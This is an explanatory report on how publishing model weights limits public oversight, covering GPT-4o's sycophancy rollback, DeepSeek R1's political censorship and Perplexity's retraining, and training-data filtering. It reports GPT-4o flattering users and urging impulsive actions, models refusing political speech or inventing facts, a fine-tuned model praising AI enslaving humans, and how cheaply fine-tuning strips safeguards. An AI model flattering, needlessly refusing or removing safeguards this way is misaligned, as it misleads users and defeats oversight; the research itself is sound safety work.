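# Limits of continuing public oversight for open-weight and fine-tuned AI models

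## What publishing a model's weights takes away from public oversight

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, so a person who has the files can use it on their own machine, copy it and alter it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all published language models this way. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 such models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

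By contrast, a hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, stays on its operator's machines, and people use it over a network. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases that developers call open leave out the training data or the full code. Without those, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter less for oversight than the weights, because the weights are enough to run and change the model.

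The commonest way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than the original training used. People also merge several models into one, or compress a model so that it fits on a smaller machine. The released model they start from is the base model, and whatever they make from it is a derivative. All this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, as the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, noted in a 2024 report on open weights. Derivatives therefore appear fast. Seven weeks after OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* already listed 62 fine-tuned versions and 54 compressed ones. (Hugging Face is the main site where people upload and find open models.)

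A model's defaults are how it behaves when no one has instructed or retrained it to behave otherwise, including its tone, what it refuses, and how readily it contradicts the user. In its April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and conceded that a single default can't capture every preference. A public authority can reasonably take an interest in a default that reaches so many people.

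### Four steps, and who has to be running the model

Continuing public oversight of a model means that a public body, such as a regulator, can do four things for as long as people use the model:

1. see how the model behaves in use;
2. judge that behaviour against a publicly set standard;
3. get the behaviour changed where it falls short;
4. check that the change took hold.

Each step depends on who runs the model. Seeing how the model behaves in use requires an operator who has records of real conversations and can be made to share them, perhaps in summary. Judging that behaviour requires only a standard and a copy or a service to test, though the test is informative only if people are using the same version. To get a change made, a regulator needs someone who can replace the model for everybody and who will obey an order or yield to pressure. Checking the change works only if the old version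 has stopped running elsewhere, because testing the corrected model gives no information about uncorrected copies.

A single company can meet all four assumptions for a hosted model. Oversight may still not take place, because the company may refuse access or there may be no public standard to apply, but the regulator at least knows which company to ask.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by contrasting two OpenAI releases from 2025. The paper is a survey by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

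On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes was responsible, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The test results were good and a small user trial went well, so OpenAI launched the update even though some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off.

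OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could see ChatGPT's sycophancy in its own data. Outsiders could see it too, because they were all using the same model and could compare its responses. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread complaints from users and AI experts. OpenAI judged the behaviour against its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Changing it took a decision by one company. Anyone could then check the change by putting the same questions to ChatGPT again, although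 only OpenAI could confirm which weights were producing the answers.

No public body did any of this, and the Model Spec is a company's standard, even though the company publishes it. The GPT-4o rollback is therefore evidence that the means of oversight existed, but it is hardly an example of public oversight. A regulator with the legal power could have ordered the same rollback and then tested the result.

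OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them with minimal conditions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model needs a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs a device with 16 GB, which many laptops have.

The models have spread widely. Hugging Face showed 3.6 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b for the month to late September 2025. *Models I'm tracking* (morinaga, 2026), a hobbyist's digest of Hugging Face statistics, gave 5.17 million on 6 September 2026, presumably also a monthly count. The page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* showed 7.4 million for the month to late May 2026. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so automated tests and bots inflate the total, while a company that downloads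 a model once and serves it to thousands of customers may count as one. Still, they find that adoption of gpt-oss-120b ran at roughly 17 to 20 times their benchmark for models of its size. Nobody can work out from download counts how many copies exist or how many people use them.

Suppose a researcher now found in gpt-oss the fault that GPT-4o had.

OpenAI receives no information about how copies of its two gpt-oss models are used on other people's machines. At launch it did not offer the models through its paid interface, so it had little traffic of its own to study. Firms that run the models for customers can each observe their own service, but no one observes all use of the models.

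Of the steps in oversight, publishing the weights weakens judging the model least. Anyone can download the original and test it for as long as they like, but the results apply only to the original. Derivatives can behave quite differently. For example, one company retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to change its political answers. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often failed to flag it. Removing safeguards on purpose is cheap, and users have published thousands of models altered in that way.

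Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot change or withdraw the copies other people hold. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of gpt-oss, but nobody holding the old one would have to install it. Deleting the files from its own Hugging Face page would not remove copies held elsewhere. In an early list of the most downloaded gpt-oss models, posted on Hugging Face, three of the top five were conversions that other groups had uploaded under their own names. A developer may not even control where the weights are first distributed. The French company Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

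Even a developer that wanted to confirm that users had switched would have no register of copies to check against.

OpenAI responded by doing more testing before release. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that the resulting model did not reach the "high" level of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method. This approach is sensible for dangers that a developer can name in advance, but it helps much less with faults in a model's default behavior. None of OpenAI's checks stopped the flattery in GPT-4o, and the company concluded that real-world use helps it spot problems with subtle changes in tone or style. If a developer discovers such faults through use after publishing a model's weights, it cannot correct the copies that others have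 already downloaded. The NTIA saw a similar problem for lawmakers, because the evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might arise only after its release.

Publishing weights also protects users from unwanted changes to a model. OpenAI's April update made GPT-4o worse for everyone in a day, through the same control that let OpenAI repair it in a day. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and hundreds of millions of people got a different model without having asked for one. Nobody can change the model this way for a person who runs gpt-oss on their own computer.

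### What outsiders gain

Publishing a model's weights makes independent scrutiny much easier. Someone testing a hosted model sends text and reads the replies, and the operator may replace the model between tests. With the weights, a researcher can examine the calculations inside the model, retrain it to see which abilities its refusals hide, and let others repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with risk, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. OpenAI published gpt-oss with its chain of thought (the working text a model writes before its answer) fully visible and avoided training that text directly, hoping researchers would use it to build monitoring systems. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety faults. Regulators benefit too, because they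 can test an open model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't detect the test.

Users can run and change an open-weight model without going through its developer. This prevents the developer from monitoring its use, but it also produces most of the other benefits. A hospital or a bank can use the model without sending confidential records to the developer, and for the same reason the developer can't see what the model does there. Communities can adapt a model to a language or culture that its developer neglected. Organisations with small budgets get capable tools, and a handful of firms make fewer of the decisions about AI.

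Users also trick hosted models into giving forbidden answers, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken safeguards. The NTIA therefore asks how much risk releasing weights adds to what closed models and older technologies already allow, which it calls a marginal question. That seems the right comparison for deciding whether a developer should publish, but it doesn't restore any of the four steps once the weights are public.

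### Who can still act after release

Six kinds of party keep some influence over a released model. Four of them are hosting platforms, which distribute model files; cloud providers, which rent out computers; inference providers, which run the model themselves and sell its answers; and deploying companies, which build the model into products.

| Party | See it in use | Judge it | Get it changed | Check the change |
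|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only on services it runs | Yes, for the original | Can offer a new version, can't impose it | Only on services it runs |
| Hosting platform | No, only uploads and downloads | Yes, by testing uploaded models | Can remove files from its site | Only on its site |
| Cloud or inference provider | Inference provider: its own traffic; cloud provider: usually less | Yes | Can stop serving the model or replace it | On its own machines |
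| Deploying company | In its own product | Yes | In its own product | In its own product |
| Individual user | Own conversations | Yes, informally | Own copy | Own copy |
| State | Through the other parties | Yes, and it can set the public standard | Can order parties within its jurisdiction to act | Can inspect those parties |

Every party except the state controls only its own part of the system, and the state mostly acts through the others. Its reach depends a good deal on the size of the model. Large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a regulator can issue orders to firms. In November 2026 the price-comparison page *gpt-oss-20b API Pricing & Speed* listed 12 providers selling access to the smaller OpenAI model. Orders to all 12 would make the model harder to get but would not affect copies running on laptops. Geography also limits regulators. Chinese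 developers accounted for 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, so the developer of a popular model will often be beyond the reach of a regulator in Europe or the United States, which then has to turn to whichever platforms and companies it can reach.

Technical research offers only modest help so far. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five groups, and most of them concern work done before full release: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing how they behave after tampering, and releasing them in stages. Only the fifth group, on provenance and forensics, deals with models already in circulation. Provenance means the record or proof of which base model a derivative came from. At present, much of that record is a label on a Hugging Face page that names the parent model. Lambert and Brand rely on this label to count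 derivatives, so their count misses any that are unlabeled or never uploaded.

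## DeepSeek R1 and the company that retrained its political answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 rivalled the best American models at a fraction of the cost, but it refused to discuss many topics in Chinese politics. *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's own chatbot often dodged sensitive questions or repeated official positions. People who ran R1 on their own machines, where a filter on DeepSeek's website could not affect it, got the same kind of answers, so the behaviour was in the weights.

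Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. Most were questions people had posted on Reddit or Twitter. On these prompts R1 skipped its usual reasoning. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it simply refused. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. (The English figure is 100%, but only because they had picked the prompts that way.)

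Chinese law probably explains much of this. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China audits how models respond to politically sensitive questions. This comes closer to the four steps of oversight than anything OpenAI faced over GPT-4o. China has a published standard, a regulator that tests models against it, and companies that change their models when told to, although the standard requires censorship.

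The state's influence seems to have grown with DeepSeek's success. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports tests by the non-profit SpeechMap, which put 50 sensitive questions to successive DeepSeek models in Chinese. V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, gave complete answers to 52% of them. The figure fell to 30% for R1 and 2% for R1-0528, a May 2025 update. In English, the update was slightly more open than the original. But even a government with this much influence over a developer can restrict only later releases. Anyone who had downloaded the January version of R1 could keep using or modifying it.

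### How Perplexity made R1 1776

On 18 February 2025, less than a month after R1's release, the American AI search company Perplexity announced R1 1776, a fine-tuned version that it said had the censorship removed. Perplexity published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's account of the method. Human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise those topics in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let it train on them, excluding any with personal information. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity fine-tuned the model on curated pairs of questions and answers.

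To test the retrained model, Perplexity wrote a separate set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how often R1 1776 evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as fully uncensored and no worse than the original at mathematics and reasoning.

A private company saw a fault in the model's defaults, judged it by a standard it had chosen, and corrected it in its own copy. It didn't need permission from DeepSeek or any government. It also evaluated the result itself, using a fixed set of questions about topics it already knew to look for.

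### The refusals that came back

Independent tests partly confirmed the change. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 of their English prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's paid interface and found no censored answers. They also asked two OpenAI models to compare the factual accuracy of its answers with that of uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 preferred R1 1776 in only 42% of comparisons, and o3 in 37.5%. These percentages deserve some caution because the judges were language models. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

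Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report a more serious problem in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They got each model to suggest topics it might refuse, tested those, and used the refused topics to search for more, rather than relying on a fixed list of questions. One model they tested was a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The original version, which stores each weight in 16 bits, discussed Chinese politics freely. A version compressed to 8 bits per weight refused, in both English and Chinese, ten groups of topics that the uncompressed model had discussed. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model said it could not answer.

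Companies that compress a model expect its behaviour to stay roughly the same. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model during development but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This may also explain an odd result from March, when a developer known as xlr8harder found that R1 1776 refused many requests in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. He suspected the retraining had not carried over well to Chinese, in which much of the available political text is already censored. That's plausible, but if he used Perplexity's service, he may have been testing the compressed model. He also couldn't vouch for the translations, which another AI model had made.

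Perplexity could fix its own service after outsiders told it what was wrong, but it has no such control over copies of the model. Its Hugging Face page for the full-size R1 1776 has listed 12 compressed versions and 11 further fine-tuned ones, and nobody is required to check whether the political retraining survived in any of them.

### Testing political defaults in other models

R1 is an extreme case, but other Chinese models also refuse political questions or answer them falsely. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan about 60%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described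 Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets an invented biography may not realize it is false. Pan and Xu can't prove that regulation caused these differences, but they show that the gap shrinks on less sensitive questions, which makes general technical weakness a poor explanation.

The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. On one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in only 5% of English responses and 12% of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's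 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

In December NIST published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* puts its agreement with party talking points at about 26% in Chinese, level with R1-0528, but at 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. (NIST had expanded its question set, so these scores don't compare directly with September's.)

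NIST needed no cooperation from either developer, but its political testing has not been continuous. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, reports capability and cost but no political results. The political tests also check for the narratives of only one government, a rival of the United States, which funds the tests. An American agency can legitimately measure this, but it is a narrow standard for judging political defaults.

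The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) uses a broader standard, international human rights law. In March 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, asked ten models in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

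| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models look quite ordinary here. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none. The Board could not tell whether developers had chosen these patterns or the models had learned them from their training data.

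Language also matters. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards the Chinese government's positions when answering in Chinese than in English. Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about which models have a problem if one asks for flyers in English and the other asks about Tiananmen in Chinese.

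### Fine-tuning that changes more than anyone intended

Perplexity set out to change R1's political answers. Most people fine-tune a model for other reasons, such as improving its coding or its fluency in another language, and they can shift its values without noticing.

An experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows how little data it takes to make a model censor its answers. They trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with a few censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other sensitive Chinese topics, and it more often answered unrelated science questions without reasoning first. Its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks hardly changed. A developer who used someone else's dataset containing those 30 examples and tested only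 for ability would probably never discover the censorship.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 16.1% afterwards. With Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, it rose from 0.6% to 18.8%. The model's trained refusals seem to have been shallow enough that further training on ordinary helpful answers removed some of them.

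In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For example, the fine-tuned model praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice.

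In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect. One reading is that the model learned what sort of assistant would secretly sabotage its user, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

The team published an extended version in *Nature* in January 2026, with rates as high as 50% in a newer model. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined why the bad behaviour spreads. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the trained area, but that general misbehaviour is a more efficient and stable solution, so ordinary training tends to produce it. All these experiments used deliberately bad data, unlike most fine-tuning, but they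 show that the subject of a training set is a poor guide to which behaviour it will change.

R1 1776 may be a mild example of retraining causing a side effect. Perplexity said its aim was to remove political censorship, but in the search by Rager and colleagues, the compressed version of R1 1776 answered requests about drugs and academic cheating that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight model refused. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one search per model.

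### How much of the defaults derivatives keep

This matters to regulators because testing a base model takes much less work than testing everything made from it. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. People had built more than 2,800 models on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. If those models keep its defaults, a single test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covers them too.

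Some derivatives clearly keep the political positions of the Chinese models they build on. Colville and colleagues tested a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Qwen2.5 and has received government grants. Its answer to a question in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang presented the allegations alongside official denials. In one run, the model's output described it as developed by Alibaba and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek V3, gave a balanced answer to a question in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", the answer called Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

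The researchers tested models from ten companies, including Chinese developers, and found some state guidance in every model. None of the retraining attempts they examined had removed all of it. Their definition of state guidance is broad, though, covering soft propaganda, such as playing down criticism or recommending officially approved sources, as well as refusals and slogans. They asked each question three times, and the study is qualitative, so it can show that inheritance happens but not how common it is.

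Other evidence suggests the opposite. DeepSeek made six smaller models by distillation, which means training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through all six and found censorship in at most 0.3% of cases, and in 0.15% for the largest, which was built on Llama. Yet Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model refused a wide range of topics sensitive to the party.

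These results are hard to reconcile, though the methods differed. Naseh and colleagues reused questions that had triggered censorship in the full R1, while Rager and colleagues had the model itself identify its forbidden topics and write the test requests. Perhaps the distilled model censors different topics from the full R1. This is also a problem for base-model testing, because a list of questions that exposes the original model's faults can miss those of a model derived from it.

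Defaults probably survive often when nobody tries to change them, survive in part when somebody does, and sometimes disappear unintentionally. No survey of a representative sample of derivatives has measured how often defaults survive when nobody tries to change them.

### Who should set a model's values

The case for overseeing base models depends on that first group. Most developers who build on Qwen or DeepSeek have no interest in Chinese politics and neither the money nor the knowledge to retrain the model's political answers, so they will pass on whatever restrictions it came with. Permissive licences also let companies, including American ones, do this without telling users which model a product is built on. The Oversight Board argues that a restriction in a base model can suppress a whole category of expression in every product built on it, and that downstream companies may struggle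 to override it.

The best objection to testing base models is that a clean result guarantees very little about their derivatives. Thirty training examples can teach a model to avoid a new topic, and changing the number format of its weights can bring back avoidance that retraining had removed. Only limits built in before release, perhaps by filtering the training data, have much chance of lasting, and a regulator can't demand those after release. This seems to me a good argument against certifying a base model and then trusting everything built on it. There is still a case for testing base models and publishing the results, which would give a small developer in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur a list of faults to look for.

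R1 supports the case for leaving people free to change a model's values. Its defaults followed the Chinese government's published rules, and Perplexity, a foreign company, overrode them in a month because it had the weights. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only as a hosted service, Perplexity could have complained, as ChatGPT users did, but it could not have changed the model. Any arrangement that could stop outsiders from altering a released model would also have protected Beijing's choices. It's also hard to say which public should have the authority to prevent such changes, because R1's users live under many governments and disagree about blasphemy, monarchy and Taiwan. Letting each community adapt its own copy at least avoids imposing one community's values on the rest.

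But censors can use the same freedom. Colville and colleagues point to Indian models built on DeepSeek that would not discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. They also tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5, and it refused to discuss abuses in prisons the country ran in Yemen. NurAI acknowledged the hardships of gay people when answering in English but told them to reform when answering in Malay and Indonesian. In each case a company or university, rather than the people using the chatbot, reset the model's answers, so "downstream users" is a misleading name for whoever controls the last round of training.

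International human rights law offers a partial solution, since it protects political criticism regardless of national law, and the Oversight Board has shown that it can be turned into a test. China has signed the main treaty on free expression but never ratified it, so the standard is less universal than it seems. Human rights law also offers little guidance on most defaults, such as how warm or blunt a model should be. For those, a government has a reasonable claim to set conditions for services offered to its public, but a much weaker claim to decide what a model does on a private computer in another country.

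## Filtering training data so that a limit survives fine-tuning

Most safeguards are easy to remove because they leave a model's knowledge in place. A developer can train a finished model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, but the model keeps what it learned about them, and a little more training can get the model to share it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning the material at all. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. If their approach works, every copy of the model lacks that knowledge, whoever runs it.

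### How the filter worked

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. They wanted a model that would fail these questions but perform normally on everything else.

Their full filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the sensitive topics, and a program searched the training data for those keywords. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, some of them labelled by experts, then scored how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material. The researchers removed documents that scored above a set threshold.

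Filtering takes little computing power because a keyword search handles most of the data. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model got the unfiltered data. The strongest filter dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase on higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. On standard tests of general ability, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

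A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a stricter test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter test.

### How much fine-tuning the gap withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 sensitive documents, going through the set twice. The attack took about 10,000 steps, or updates to the weights, and used 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

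The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and better on some tests. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while having no effect on the filtered models.

Other work supports the view that safeguards added late are weak. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had special defences, but at least one method got each of them to comply with harmful requests while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. *TamperBench* also points out that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, whereas outside testers tend to break them within several hundred. That's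 a reason for some caution about *Deep Ignorance* too, since its authors ran the attacks themselves.

Even taken at face value, 10,000 steps isn't much, because the paper acknowledges that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. It suggests that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons should be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute.

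A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made it much harder to get answers this way, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

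This matters because many AI products now search the web and add the results to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the papers directly, so the model would add little. That seems right for their small models, which were weaker than other open models of their size. It's less reassuring for a strong model, which might explain and combine papers that a novice couldn't follow. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

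### What it costs to fill the gap

Several groups tested filtering again in 2026, and their results range from encouraging to rather damaging.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data with removing whole documents. After word-by-word filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

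They also compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Undoing the word-by-word filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing the unlearning. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found. The two studies used different topics, models and measures, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that "ten times more durable" doesn't hold for document filtering in general.

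For a later defence, described in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of the removed documents to push the model away from predicting them. In a model with about a billion weights, restoring normal performance on medical papers took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size. However, an attacker could still restore the billion-weight model's performance with only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train it.

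Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined how much it costs to undo data filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins left out of the training data. The filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. They also estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take under $100 of computing, provided the attacker already had suitable text. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which helped produce the *Deep Ignorance* study, so they are unlikely to be hostile to it.

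Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge filtering most directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue mathematically that how little a model knows about a topic doesn't determine how fast it can learn that topic. As an extreme case, they construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden task and learns it in a single step. They then attack the published *Deep Ignorance* models and find that the filtered model's advantage depends on how the attacker sets up the fine-tuning. Under some set-ups, the advantage disappears or reverses.

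Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no real resistance. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against certifying a model on the basis of what it doesn't know. The attacks were short, with only three runs for each set-up. In the comparison where the filtered model caught up on the questions it was trained on, it still trailed on new ones, scoring 54% against 60%. A regulator should still take the warning seriously, because an attacker needs only one set-up that works.

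### What a public body could inspect

Filtering suits public oversight in one respect, because it happens before release, when there is only one developer to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important techniques for open models. In a full-access audit, auditors get the weights and fine-tune the model as an attacker might, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

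A public body would need the power to obtain the keyword list, the classifier, its threshold and a sample of what the filter removed, because the published files seldom show what a developer left out. The UK AI Security Institute says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering, but nobody outside the companies knows their methods in detail or how well they work. Some of the inspection would have to stay confidential. O'Brien and colleagues withheld, as a precaution, the text they had removed.

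The inspectors could then attack the finished model and record how much they spent to restore the missing knowledge. Given the results above, the public would learn more from that figure (for example, "under $100 with suitable text") than from a certificate that the developer had filtered its data.

Every copy of the released model lacks the filtered material, and someone who fine-tunes a copy for customer service won't restore the missing virology by accident. But if the filter missed something, or scientists later recognise a new danger, the developer can filter only its next model. The scientists and doctors who wanted the missing material must also do without it, unless they retrain the model themselves.

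A government could also require developers to filter political content out of training data. Perplexity managed to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to discuss topics it had avoided partly because the model already contained the relevant facts. If DeepSeek had filtered out the Tiananmen protests, Perplexity would also have had to teach the model that history. It could have done so, since books and news reports about the protests are easy to find. But if a downstream developer didn't add the history back, its users would get a model with no information about the protests or their omission.

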